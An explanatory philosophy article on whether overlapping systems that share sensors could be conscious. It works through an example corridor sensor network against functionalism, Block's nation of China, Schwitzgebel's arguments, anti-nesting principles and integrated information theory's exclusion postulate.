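# Whether overlapping systems fed by shared sensors could be conscious

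## The question, its terms and an example network

In the philosophy of mind, overlapping consciousness is the supposed condition in which one conscious system contains another, or in which two conscious systems share a part or even an experience. Most people assume that each person has one mind, that no mind contains another, and that no two people ever share a single headache. But the physical systems that might support minds often overlap. Two regions of one brain receive signals from the same eye, and a brain is part of an organism. In machines, several processing units can read the same camera and all pass their results to one further unit.

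Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, observes that philosophers have widely dismissed overlap as counterintuitive but have seldom argued against it, while several theories of consciousness appear to imply it. So it is an open question whether there could be experience in a layered network with shared inputs, and if so, whose experience it would be. Much of the disagreement comes from words that have several meanings, so this section defines them before describing the network.

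### Experience, subjects and unity

A smoke alarm and a person can both detect smoke. There is something it is like for the person to smell it, but most people assume there is nothing it is like for the alarm to detect it. This "something it is like" is called experience, or phenomenal consciousness, as distinct from information processing alone.

A subject is whatever has an experience, or whatever the experience is for. When a patient describes a headache to a doctor, the subject of the headache is the patient, not the doctor. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a subject is. On one view, which Mørch traces to Descartes, a subject is an entity distinct from the experiences it contains or bears. On a rival view, which goes back to Hume, a subject is only a bundle of experiences that belong together. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) adopt a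 version of the bundle view, on which a subject is the largest set of experiences that all occur together. Roelofs reports in the blog post *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict* that some philosophers also think no physical system can strictly be a subject, and that a brain or an organism can only support or constitute one. These philosophers can read "this node is conscious" as "this node supports a subject", but they then have to rethink what the parts of a subject are.

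*The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example that shows what it means to have experiences "together". Mary waits at a red light while protesters cross the road. She sees the protesters, feels the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio. There is something it is like for her to have each of these experiences, and also something it is like to have them all at once. This is phenomenal unity, the kind of unity that matters for overlap. The entry distinguishes it from access unity, which holds when the contents of several states are available to the same consuming systems, such as those for speech and reasoning. Mary has access unity because she can report both what she sees and what she hears, but a "zombie" duplicate, just like her but without experience, would have it too. So if one unit in a network can use the results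 of two others together, it does not follow that any single experience contains both.

### Tokens and overlap

A type can occur many times, and a token is one particular occurrence of it. Liebesman's example in *Types and Tokens* is a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!", which contains two word types and four word tokens. Similarly, pain is a type, and the pain that one patient feels at nine this morning is a token. Two people who hear the same trumpet have two token experiences, even if what they hear is alike in every detail. When we say they have "the same experience", we normally mean only that their experiences are of the same type.

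Overlap has an exact definition in mereology, the formal study of parts and wholes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) gives it, x and y overlap when there is some z that is part of x and also part of y:

*Oxy* =df ∃z(*Pzx* ∧ *Pzy*)

Two semi-detached houses overlap in this sense because the wall between them is part of both. Standard mereology also counts everything as part of itself, so a mug overlaps its handle, since the handle is part of both the mug and itself. A whole therefore overlaps each of its parts, and a conscious whole with a conscious part would be a case of overlap.

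### The network

Six sensors, s1 to s6, stand in a row along a corridor. Each sends a 1 when it detects movement and a 0 otherwise. Above them are three nodes, units that process incoming signals and pass on a result. Node A reads s1 to s4. Node B reads s3 to s6, so s3 and s4 feed both nodes. Node C reads only A and B.

The network comes in three versions, which differ only in the links among the nodes.

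| Version | Links among A, B and C | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B signal to C | None |
| 2 | As in version 1, and A and B also signal each other | Between A and B |
| 3 | As in version 1, and C also signals back to A and B, which have no direct link | Between A and C, and between B and C |

Version 1 is feedforward, meaning that no signal returns to where it started. Versions 2 and 3 are recurrent. In version 2, C does not affect A or B, so it is outside the loop. In version 3, all three nodes belong to loops, and A can affect B only through C. The sensors in every version send signals but never receive any. These details matter because different theories of consciousness emphasize different ones. Recurrent processing theory ties experience to signals that return, while integrated information theory (IIT) relies on Φ, a measure of how much a system's causal structure would lose if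 the system were cut at its weakest point.

In the version 1 hierarchy, C can receive the same input from different patterns of sensor activity. If A and B each send C the number of active sensors among the four they read, then someone standing in the middle of the corridor, who activates only s3 and s4, makes A send 2 and B send 2. People at the two ends who activate s1, s2, s5 and s6 while the middle stays empty produce the same pair of numbers, although A and B receive different signals. The top of a hierarchy can therefore lack information that the lower levels have. Agreement between A and B is also weaker evidence that their counts are accurate than it seems, because a fault in s3 would push both counts in the same direction.

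### Three things that "distributed experience" can mean

Someone who suggests that experience is distributed over this network could have any of three claims in mind:

- The node claim: A, B and C each have an experience of their own.
- The network claim: the network as a whole has one experience.
- The sharing claim: A and B have one and the same token experience of what s3 and s4 report.

The node claim does not establish the network claim. Roelofs points out in *Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure* that the solar system contains conscious brains but is not, on any everyday view, conscious itself. A human organism also contains a conscious brain, and most people do call the organism conscious. Roelofs attributes the difference to how the brain is connected to the rest of the system. A brain is sensitive to what happens to the organism and controls what the organism does, but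 it has virtually no effect on the behaviour of the solar system. By that standard, the case for attributing A's experience to the network is weak in version 1, where A responds to four of the six sensors and affects only C. The case is somewhat stronger in version 3, where A and B can also affect each other.

The network claim also does not establish the node claim. Mørch's example is the usual view of neurons, on which they belong to a larger conscious structure in the brain but are not individually conscious. Someone who accepts both claims accepts nesting, in which conscious systems exist inside a conscious system. On Roelofs's account, this need not add any experience to the world. The organism and its brain are two subjects, but they share a single stream of consciousness, and the consciousness of one is nothing over and above that of the other.

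The sharing claim is the most demanding. Mørch defines overlapping consciousness as two subjects having some, but not all, of the numerically same experiences, and allows that each may have experiences the other lacks, as in a Venn diagram. For A and B, experiences based on s1 and s2 would belong to A only, those based on s5 and s6 to B only, and those based on s3 and s4 to both. The claim presupposes that A and B are both conscious, but they could both be conscious without sharing an experience, just as two people who hear the same trumpet each have their own experience of it. Perfectly matching experiences would not be enough either, because they would still be two tokens of one type.

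### Shared input, shared parts and shared states

Two kitchen radios tuned to the same station share an input, since a signal from one source reaches both, but they have no part in common. The semi-detached houses share a part, the wall. As an example of a shared state, Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, imagines conjoined twins with a single liver. When the liver breaks down alcohol, both twins are metabolising alcohol, but there is only one instance of that activity, and it belongs to both.

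A and B clearly share an input in the network, since a single event, s3 switching to 1, has one effect in A and another in B. The sharing claim also requires a single mental state that belongs to both nodes. Bayne (2010), in *Phenomenal Unity*, individuates token experiences by their subject, their time and their phenomenal property (what having the experience is like), so if A and B are different subjects, no token experience belongs to both. Roelofs replies that the liver shows why such a rule needs adjusting for things that have parts in common, and proposes that one experience might belong to two subjects provided that they overlap. The liver does show that an activity can belong to two organisms, but it does not show that an experience can belong to two subjects, because metabolism, unlike experience, does not exist *for* anyone.

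If Roelofs's proviso is right, it matters a good deal whether A and B overlap, and in version 1 that depends on where we draw their boundaries. If A and B are each only the device that does the counting, the sensors belong to their surroundings and A and B do not overlap. If each system also includes the four sensors it reads, s3 and s4 are parts of both, so A and B overlap by definition.

Ordinary usage does not settle which is correct. People call a remote control part of the stereo system even when it is across the room, and they could likewise call a sensor part of the node that reads it. Mereology does not settle it either, because its notion of a part covers arbitrary portions as well as functional components. If a counting device and its sensors together make up a thing, then both that thing and the device alone are candidates for consciousness. Deciding between them requires a theory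 of consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies one such theory to a system of six units, in which a set of four qualifies as conscious in its own right and the other two are background conditions for that set. A person's eyes might similarly be parts of the person but not of whatever in the person is conscious.

Even the generous boundary supports the sharing claim less than it seems to. The twins share the liver that metabolises the drink, whereas A and B share only the sensors that supply the signal, and each then processes it separately. A and B are more like twins with one throat and two livers, who would share the drink but metabolise it separately. A defender of the sharing claim would have to hold that the experience takes place in s3 and s4 themselves, or at least that it does not depend on what A and B each do with the signal.

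The links in versions 2 and 3 create larger groupings that someone might take to be conscious, though a link between two nodes does not make either one part of the other. In version 3, A and C form one loop and B and C form another, so these two groupings share C regardless of which systems the sensors belong to. The whole network contains each of its nodes in every version, so anyone who holds both the node claim and the network claim must accept overlap, even without an argument about sensors.

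### Where the positions part

Philosophers who agree on every fact about the wiring can still disagree about what suffices for experience. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever the system is made of. For them, a full account of what the nodes do and how they affect one another could in principle settle whether the network has experience, though they may require far more than counting. Lerchner (2026) rejects this, arguing that an artificial system's architecture could never make it conscious, and that only its physical make-up could. On that view, the table of versions can't settle the question because it omits the network's physical constitution.

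They also disagree about whether conscious systems may overlap. Under an anti-nesting principle, no conscious system can contain another, so the node claim and the network claim can't both be true. A and B could still both be conscious while sharing two unconscious sensors. IIT's exclusion postulate is stricter and rules this out, because it allows only one conscious system among any that overlap. Roelofs accepts overlap, but Mørch argues that it leads to a contradiction if subjects are bundles of experiences.

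The remaining dispute is about how many subjects there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider global workspace theories, which hold that information is conscious when a central "workspace" broadcasts it widely to other systems in the brain. They imagine a workspace that feeds two clusters of such systems, with some information reaching both clusters and some reaching only one. They doubt that there must be a sharp line between one subject whose systems take up information unevenly and two subjects that share some of their information. The same doubt applies to version 2 of the network, where the traffic between A and B could grow from one signal an hour to thousands a second. If subjects always come in whole numbers, there must be a point in that increase at which two become one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson think that there may be no such point, and that for some systems the number of subjects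 is indeterminate or lies between whole numbers.

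## The view that the right organisation is enough

Functionalism is the main reason philosophers take spread-out minds seriously. If causal role alone determines a mental state, then how far apart a system's parts are and what they are made of matter only if they change how the parts work together.

Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a toy theory of pain. Skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist removes the words "pain" and "worry" but keeps the causal pattern. Skin damage causes a first state, which causes an "Ouch" and a second state, and the second state causes a wrinkled brow. On this theory, to be in pain is to be in the first state of such a pattern. The theory is far too simple, because, as Block notes, one could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a recorded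 "Ouch" that fits the pattern and feels nothing. Functionalists hope the same procedure will work for some much richer theory.

One reason to think the right organisation is enough for consciousness is that very different bodies seem to share mental states. *Putnam on identity theory* reproduces Hilary Putnam's version of this argument, which compares mammals with octopuses. If the two share even one mental state, and the chemistry behind it differs, that state can't simply be a particular state of the brain. The role the state plays is the obvious thing for them to have in common.

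Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives probably the strongest argument for this view. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour, including what they say about their experience, never changes. If the all-silicon system at the end had no experience, then either experience vanished with a single chip, or it faded while the person kept insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both very implausible and concludes that functional organisation fully determines experience.

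In a companion to the gradual-replacement argument, a switch flips a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon one, and their experience supposedly changes each time without their noticing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change of this kind. Critics can say the same about gradual replacement, but this is harder to accept because the person would be wrong about nearly all of their experience for a long time. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, adds that Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with a world in which only neurons and similar cells can carry out the organisation that consciousness needs.

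If the replacement argument works, any system that copies a conscious system's organisation closely enough is also conscious, even if its parts communicate by radio. The argument doesn't apply to the corridor network, which isn't a copy of anything conscious. To decide whether that network is conscious, a functionalist also has to say which kinds of organisation are enough for consciousness.

### Block's nation of China

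Block meant his own example to show that functionalism counts too many things as having minds. He starts from a machine table, a list that gives the output and next state for each combination of current state and input. He then imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state, and lights show the inputs. Each man carries out one line of a table that describes you, and he needs to understand only that line. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M.

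Block then replaces the little men with the billion inhabitants of China. Each has a two-way radio, satellites display the state card where everyone can see it, and the whole population controls an artificial body for an hour. During that hour the system has your functional organisation, because it would respond to any input as you would. So a functionalist who thinks this kind of table captures the mind has to credit the system with your mental states. Block immediately doubts whether the system has any experience at all, and calls this the Absent Qualia Argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience).

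He doubts that the nation has experience for two reasons. We know that brains can have experience, because we have brains and we have experience, but we know nothing similar about nations. The nation was also designed to mimic us, so the design explains its winces and screams better than pain does. His doubt doesn't depend on distance or speed. He sees nothing absurd in a person whose brain is connected to their body by radio, and he accepts that we might one day meet intelligent beings so slow that we could only follow their conversations with time-lapse photography. He even admits that a lump of grey tissue is no more plausible as a seat of experience than a group of little men.

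Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that Block's nation had far too few people. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they estimated that representing a mind's complexity would take 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people or more, so many that our intuitions about a billion people may not apply. This reply doesn't refute Block's points about design and about what we know of brains, but those points only weaken the evidence that the nation has experience and don't show that it has none.

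### From squids and ants to the United States

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, starts from similar cases but argues for the opposite conclusion. Materialists hold that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Most also accept that rabbits are conscious and that intelligent aliens could be. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone who accepts this should probably accept a conscious nation too.

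He imagines two species to make the case. The Sirian supersquid has most of its brain spread among its thousand tentacles. Its nerves carry light signals, so it can detach its limbs and send them across the sea while they still think together as one animal. Each squid uses its own wavelength, which keeps its thoughts private even when its limbs mingle with another squid's. The Antarean anthead looks like a woolly mammoth, talks, marries and enjoys Shakespeare, but its head and hump contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, but none of them understands Shakespeare. If both species are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals.

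Schwitzgebel adds that the squids have begun to experiment with exchanging limbs and with compatible signals. A limb that worked for two squids at once would be the kind of shared part that overlap requires. But the story leaves open whether the squids would share an experience or the limb would contribute to two separate ones.

The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, far fewer than the roughly 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain, but Schwitzgebel argues that the traffic between people is comparable to the traffic between neurons. With about 10³ connections per neuron, the brain has around 10¹⁴ connections. A human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and much of what people see is the work of other people. If 1/300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as information passing between people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

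Transferring a lot of information is not much evidence of consciousness by itself, and Schwitzgebel agrees that a gigantic computer download would presumably not be conscious. So he also points to how the country uses its information. Its army moves around mountains rather than into them, its census counts its population, and its diplomats announce its positions to other countries. He thinks the country coordinates and monitors itself at least as much as a small mammal does.

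Two of the objections that philosophers sent Schwitzgebel matter for sensor networks. Fred Dretske suggested that the country's representations depend on the minds of others, much as a mercury column represents temperature only because people use it as a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that citizens are parts of the country rather than outside users. That answer doesn't work for the corridor network, whose 1s mean "movement" because its builders, who are outside it, use them that way. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a group may owe its abilities mainly to its clever members and only slightly to the relations between them. An anthead run by two little people in constant conversation would be an extreme case. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also depend mostly on one visual subsystem, which passes on the result.

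He considers three other ways to avoid this conclusion: denying that anyone is conscious, restricting consciousness to very few kinds of system, or requiring neurons. He thinks each has its own problems, and he is not sure whether his argument gives reason to believe that a nation is conscious or only challenges materialists. Some materialists resisted the idea less than he expected. In *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers*, Schwitzgebel (2014) reports that about half of the materialist philosophers who answered his emails did not rule it out. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not cover six sensors and three counters, because it depends on flexible goals and self-monitoring, which they lack.

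### Chapline's sensor network

Chapline (1997), in *Sentient Networks*, discusses a case much closer to the corridor example, a network that watches for dangers such as a biological attack. It has to interpret ambiguous signals quickly, but the number of possible explanations can grow exponentially, so one central processor would be too slow. Chapline proposes spreading the work over the network using a design called a Helmholtz machine, named after the nineteenth-century scientist who suggested that we perceive by inferring the probable causes of sensory input.

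The machine has sensors at the bottom and layers of simple processors, or "hidden units", above them. Each unit is either on or off. It adds up the signals from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and the total determines the probability that it switches on. The explanation of the data is the pattern of on and off across all the hidden units. If unit *j* has state *aⱼ* (1 for on, 0 for off) and switches on with probability *pⱼ*, the network settles on explanation α with probability

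*Q*(α) = ∏ⱼ *pⱼ*^*aⱼ* × (1 − *pⱼ*)^(1 − *aⱼ*)

In other words, we multiply the probabilities of what each node does. Suppose A, B and C worked like this, and someone stood in the middle of the corridor, so that A had a 0.9 probability of switching on and B had 0.8. If C then had a 0.1 probability of switching on, the pattern "A on, B on, C off" would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. No single node holds that explanation, because "C off" also occurs in other patterns. This is a clear sense in which a network can represent something that none of its nodes represents alone.

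Training sets the weights, with help from a separate "generative" network that runs offline and models how causes in the world produce sensor readings. Once the weights are fixed, the machine interprets new data much as a feedforward network does. The network also needs a clock if its nodes are far apart and communicate by radio. Chapline assigns each node a time slot for sending and receiving, so that it can power down for the rest of the cycle to save energy.

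He then turns from perception to consciousness. He cites Francis Crick and Christof Koch's suggestion that consciousness is closely related to 40 Hz oscillations in the cortex, along with evidence that an internal clock coordinates cortical activity. Each layer of the network can represent features on a two-dimensional surface, and he makes the mathematical claim that surfaces with a sufficiently complicated topology can be joined into one continuous three-dimensional representation only with an internal clock and a time slot for each node. Human brains seem to use such representations of the world. He concludes that a slightly modified Helmholtz machine might provide a framework for artificial consciousness.

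The step from a clock to experience is much weaker than the rest of the paper. A rhythm that accompanies consciousness in the cortex might be a cause of it, a side effect or just one condition among many. Every ordinary computer also has a clock. A three-dimensional model of the surroundings would help a network combine its data, but Chapline gives no reason why having one should involve experience. His proposal also leaves open whose experience it would be, because A and C have a joint state, as do B and C and the whole network.

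### What workspaces and loops require

Global workspace theory and recurrent processing theory are more specific about the organisation that consciousness needs. On workspace theories, specialised subsystems do most of the brain's work unconsciously and compete or cooperate to get their results broadcast. *Hierarchical consciousness* (Riddle and Schooler, 2024) describes the result as a single stream that integrates information from across the brain's modules, and on these theories consciousness arises only in that stream.

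The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that experience begins when higher brain areas send signals back to lower ones and the areas start to affect each other. It does not require a broadcast. When a picture appears, signals first sweep from the eyes up through the visual areas, and Lamme holds that this sweep is unconscious however far it gets.

The three versions of the corridor network compare as follows.

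| Version | Workspace theory | Recurrent processing theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C collects results but sends them nowhere | No loop, so no experience |
| 2 | A and B trade results, with no common workspace | A and B form a loop, and C is outside it |
| 3 | C collects results and sends them back to both | C forms a loop with A and another with B |

Version 3 is the best candidate on both theories, while version 2 is a better candidate on the second than on the first. We could make C more like a workspace by having it send back only the larger of the two counts, so that A and B would compete for its limited capacity. C would still have only two subsystems to broadcast to. If any loop were enough for experience, a heater and its thermostat would have experience, since each affects the other.

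Version 3 has the right organisation, but neither theory clearly implies that it is conscious. Both theories describe human or animal brains, and neither specifies how simple a system could be and still be conscious. They also differ on what the conscious subject would be. Workspace theory suggests that the network claim is right and that A and B are unconscious contributors. Recurrent processing theory is less clear, because the two loops in version 3 could belong to one conscious system or to two that share C.

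### Observers at several levels

Riddle and Schooler try to combine a single stream of consciousness at the top with further observers below it. Their Nested Observer Windows model treats the brain as a hierarchy of "observer windows". Each window is a bounded system, such as a neuron or a region of cortex, that integrates information at its own speed. Larger windows contain smaller ones and generally run more slowly.

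The model assigns a different electrical signal to each kind of relation:

- Within a window, the parts show synchrony: their activity rises and falls together, with no delay between them.
- Between windows at the same level, there is coherence, a temporary alignment with a delay. This lets them exchange information while staying separate.
- Between levels, there is cross-frequency coupling, in which the phase of a slow rhythm goes with the strength of a faster one.

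In the hippocampus, for example, a slow rhythm tracks an animal's path while faster activity in individual cells marks the places along it. There is also some evidence that coupling plays a causal role. In one experiment that Riddle and Schooler cite, electrical stimulation that combined a slow and a fast rhythm improved working memory more than either rhythm alone. However, this improvement in memory doesn't show that the smaller windows have experiences.

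Riddle and Schooler leave open whether only the top window is conscious, every window above some threshold is, or all of them are. They suggest a test using hypnosis or dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several personalities. One apparent stream of consciousness would hold a string of digits in mind while the other counted backwards. If the tasks interfered with each other less than they normally do, that would favour several streams. But the result might only show that the brain can divide its processing, not that there is a second experience.

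The corridor network is a different kind of hierarchy because C reads A and B but does not contain them. The larger window would therefore have to be the whole network. Shared sensors also make synchrony hard to interpret. If the six sensors switch on independently and equally often, the counts at A and B have a correlation of 0.5, with no delay, because each node counts four sensors and they share two. This is true even in version 1, where no signal passes between them. Someone who looked only at the correlation could mistake two separate nodes for parts of one window. Riddle and Schooler, however, require physical infrastructure that produces the synchrony, and they think this infrastructure probably has to be biological. They also allow that their three signals may not be sufficient for consciousness.

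### Rules against nesting

Functionalists who want to deny that nations are conscious can add an anti-nesting principle. Schwitzgebel (2015) explains in *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* that if groups of people have all the structural features that materialists associate with consciousness, a materialist needs some other reason to deny that the groups are conscious, and the fact that their members are conscious might provide one.

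Putnam added such a rule to his functionalist account of pain. No organism that can feel pain, he stipulated, divides into parts that separately have the kind of organisation needed for pain. His aim was to prevent a swarm of bees from counting as a single thing in pain. (Integrated information theory has a ban of its own, the exclusion postulate.)

Block shows how hard it is to state Putnam's rule properly. If the rule excludes only wholes whose parts are all sentient, it doesn't exclude the nation of China, because the nation's artificial body is not sentient. If it excludes any whole with a sentient part, it implies that pregnant women can't feel pain. So Block tries a version that excludes only wholes whose sentient parts play a crucial role in the whole's organisation. He then imagines people smaller than our elementary particles, who fly tiny spaceships to imitate the particles of carbon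 and oxygen. A traveller who eats and breathes this imitation matter for a few years comes to consist mostly of spaceships. Block thinks the traveller would still feel pain, because their brain still works the same way at the level of neurons.

François Kammerer's 2015 principle is narrower. Schwitzgebel quotes it in full in his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016). It says that a whole that would otherwise be conscious is not conscious if some part must have conscious states about the whole to play its role, and the whole depends on such roles for the organisation that would have made it conscious. Kammerer applies this to the United States, where officials and voters act on their thoughts about the country. The insects in an anthead have no thoughts about the anthead, so it can still be conscious.

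Schwitzgebel calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has seen, but has three worries. One is that it leaves room for other conscious groups. Kramer (2021) makes the same point in *What it might be like to be a group agent*. Another is that a group's experience could depend on its members' moods. He imagines Leo, who processes video from an ocean trench for a conscious group. One day Leo is depressed and keeps working only because he knows that the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. His work now seems to require his thought about the group, so on Kammerer's view the group stops seeing the trench, even though its processing and behaviour have not changed. Kammerer could answer that the role itself must require the thought, whoever performs it. But on a strict reading almost no role would require it, because Kammerer allows that something unconscious could do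 the same job.

The third worry is that the principle is arbitrary. Kammerer defends it on grounds of simplicity, arguing that if the mental states of a group's members already explain what the group does, there is no need to add a mind for the group. Schwitzgebel replies that cells or molecules could similarly explain what a person does, and we don't conclude that people have no minds. He adds that the group-level explanation is often simpler. For example, an army lands at a particular beach because it offers the clearest path to the capital, and explaining the landing by every soldier's motives would take much longer.

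This reply works against simplicity as a general rule, but less well against the narrower idea that a car and its driver don't make up a second conscious being just because the driver steers well. That idea is what makes Kammerer's principle more plausible than Putnam's. But the principle doesn't help anyone choose between the node claim and the network claim in the corridor. A and B count active sensors and have no thoughts about the network, so the principle would allow both the nodes and the whole to be conscious.

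## Integrated information theory and its ban on overlap

According to integrated information theory (IIT), a network and one of its nodes can never both be conscious, whereas Kammerer's principle would allow this in the corridor. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed IIT in 2004, and he and his colleagues published the current version, 4.0, in 2023.

IIT ties consciousness to the causal power a system has over itself, rather than to what it does for anything outside it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* points out that circuits with quite different wiring can all open a tollbooth's gate after eight coins. According to the theory, these circuits can differ in consciousness because their wiring differs. So IIT is not a functionalist theory, at least if a system's function is just the mapping from its inputs to its outputs.

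Tononi and his colleagues start from five properties that they think every experience has: it exists for whoever has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has a structure. They then ask what a physical system would need to have matching properties. The requirement of a single whole leads to their measure of integrated information, and the requirement of definite borders leads to the ban on overlap.

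### How the calculation works

Version 4.0 has two measures. The first, φₛ ("system phi"), is the loss from cutting a system at its weakest point, and is used to select among overlapping systems. The second, capital Φ, is the total integrated information in the selected system's internal structure, and is meant to measure the amount of consciousness. Version 3.0 used Φ for both purposes, as do most philosophers who discuss the ban.

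The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the system's power over itself. For each state that its units could be in, give the probability of each possible next state, and treat everything outside the system as background.
2. Cut the system into parts by replacing signals between them with random noise, and work out how much less strongly the present state then determines the next one. Do the same for the past state that led to the present one, and keep the smaller of the two losses.
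3. Repeat this for every possible cut. The weakest point is the cut that loses least in proportion to the number of connections it could sever, and the loss there is φₛ.
4. Compare φₛ across all the sets of units that overlap. The set with the most is conscious and the others are not.

Two on-off units, P and Q, show the arithmetic. Each copies the other's last state, and both are on now, so both are certain to be on at the next step. If random noise replaces both signals, each unit has an even chance of being on, and the chance that both are on falls to 1/4. The loss is

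φ = *p* × log₂(*p* ÷ *p*_cut) = 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2

where *p* is the probability with the links intact and *p*_cut is the probability with noise. Cutting only one link would lose 1. Both cuts lose 1 per connection, and when cuts tie like this the theory uses the one with the larger total, so the pair has a φₛ of 2. The calculation for past states gives the same result.

If P stops reading Q and takes its state from somewhere else, replacing the signals from Q to P with noise makes no difference, so φₛ is 0. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues explain in *System Integrated Information* (2022) that a unit that only receives signals cannot help determine the state of the rest. In general, φₛ is 0 for a set of several units unless the links form a path from each unit to every other.

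*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives an example with three noisy units, in which the sum of each unit's weighted inputs sets the probability that it switches on. When the first unit is off and the other two are on, φₛ is 0.04 for the first unit alone, 0.17 for the first and second together, and 0.13 for all three. The pair has the highest φₛ, so the third unit is treated as background to it. The trio is quite well integrated, but according to the theory it has no experience of its own because a part of it has a higher φₛ.

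A network can contain several conscious systems if they don't overlap. Marshall and colleagues simulated eight units with at least weak links among them, and found that they divide into three such systems:

| System | φₛ |
|---|---|
| One unit with a strong link to itself | 0.49 |
| A ring of five units | 0.12 |
| A pair with strong links to each other | 0.06 |

The ring shows why borders fall where they do. If we start with one of its units and add the others one at a time, φₛ stays low for the first four because some cut always avoids the strong links. It rises when the fifth unit closes the ring and falls again if we add a unit from outside. In the table, a single unit that affects itself scores surprisingly high, about four times as high as the ring.

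### The corridor network

In version 1 of the corridor network, signals only go upwards. Nothing higher up can affect anything lower down, so no set of two or more elements has any φₛ. A single node could have φₛ only if it affected its own next state, and A, B and C don't, because they just process their current inputs. So according to IIT, the network claim is false for version 1, however sophisticated its processing.

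The node claim is harder to dismiss, because a node might be a complicated device. If the parts inside A form loops, they might make up a conscious system that the diagram doesn't show. B could contain one too, and the ban would not apply because the two systems would not overlap.

In version 2, C and the sensors are outside the loop, so only A and B together can qualify, and only if each responds to the other's signals.

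According to IIT, a sensor that only sends can't be part of any larger conscious system, so A and B don't overlap just because they both read s3 and s4. The shared feed alone adds nothing to any system's integrated information. As a background condition, though, it helps determine the states of A and B, and so affects which experience the pair has. If A and B could each adjust the sensitivity of s3, the sensor would receive as well as send, and it would connect A and B much as C does in version 3.

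In version 3, the candidates are A with C, B with C, and all three together. They all contain C, so at most one of them can be conscious. Which one qualifies depends on how the nodes respond to their signals. Suppose, leaving the sensors aside, that A and B repeat what C last sent them, and that C switches on when exactly one of them was on. We then learn nothing about A's last state from C's present state unless we also know B's. So φₛ is zero for both pairs, and the trio qualifies. If C's state instead depended strongly on A and only weakly on B, A with C would probably qualify, and B would be excluded even though it constantly exchanged signals with C.

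Ties are more awkward. If A and B work identically and are in the same state, their pairings with C have exactly the same φₛ. Under Marshall and colleagues' rule, overlapping systems that tie for the highest value exclude each other, and the search continues without them. So if each pair scored higher than the trio, the trio would be conscious despite having less φₛ than either pair. If A's pairing then scored even slightly higher than B's, A and C would be the conscious system instead.

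*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) raised a similar problem for version 3.0. If neurons and whole lobes of the brain gave equal maximum values, the exclusion postulate could not determine which level was conscious. A rule for ties can give an answer, but it is hard to see why the presence of experience should depend on such a rule.

### Shared inputs inside a loop

Shared inputs matter much more when the units that share them also affect one another. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares two six-unit networks. The first is a simple ring in which each unit copies the one before it. The second is a lattice whose units have different functions and richer connections. Under the theory, each network counts as one conscious system, but the ring has a Φ of 7.65 and the lattice has 11,452. Preliminary work suggests that lattices reach especially high Φ when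 their units have partly overlapping inputs and outputs. The back of the human cortex has roughly this layout, which is one reason Tononi and his colleagues think it is the seat of consciousness.

Researchers had mostly studied such networks one at a time by computer. In *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, Mayeux (2026) gives a general proof, verified by a proof-checking program, for rings whose units have overlapping inputs. Each unit reads itself and the next two units clockwise, and switches on if an odd number of those three are on. Neighbours therefore share two of their three inputs. If the ring has at least eight units and the number of units is not a multiple of three, the whole ring has a φₛ above 4 and every smaller set of its units has a φₛ below 4. For a ring of twenty units, all on, Φ is more than 26 million.

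If IIT is right, a ring like this has one subject, and no neighbourhood within it has an experience of its own. Under the theory, overlapping inputs can help to make one large subject, but they don't let two subjects share an experience, so the theory doesn't support the sharing claim.

### Why there can be only one

*Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* explains that before version 3.0, IIT allowed conscious systems to overlap partly or completely. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented version 3.0 in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. This version includes the ban on overlap, called exclusion, on the grounds that every experience has unique borders. The measure of integration evidently works without the ban, so the ban needs its own justification.

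*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* justifies the ban partly by appealing to experience. It describes someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience includes the whole scene in front of them, not just its left side, and it does not include the wall behind their head. Tononi and his colleagues infer that the physical system behind an experience must also consist of a definite set of units. To choose the set, they add the principle that "what exists is what exists the most". They argue that if one set counts as a conscious whole because it has the most φₛ, the sets that overlap it and have less should be excluded for the same reason.

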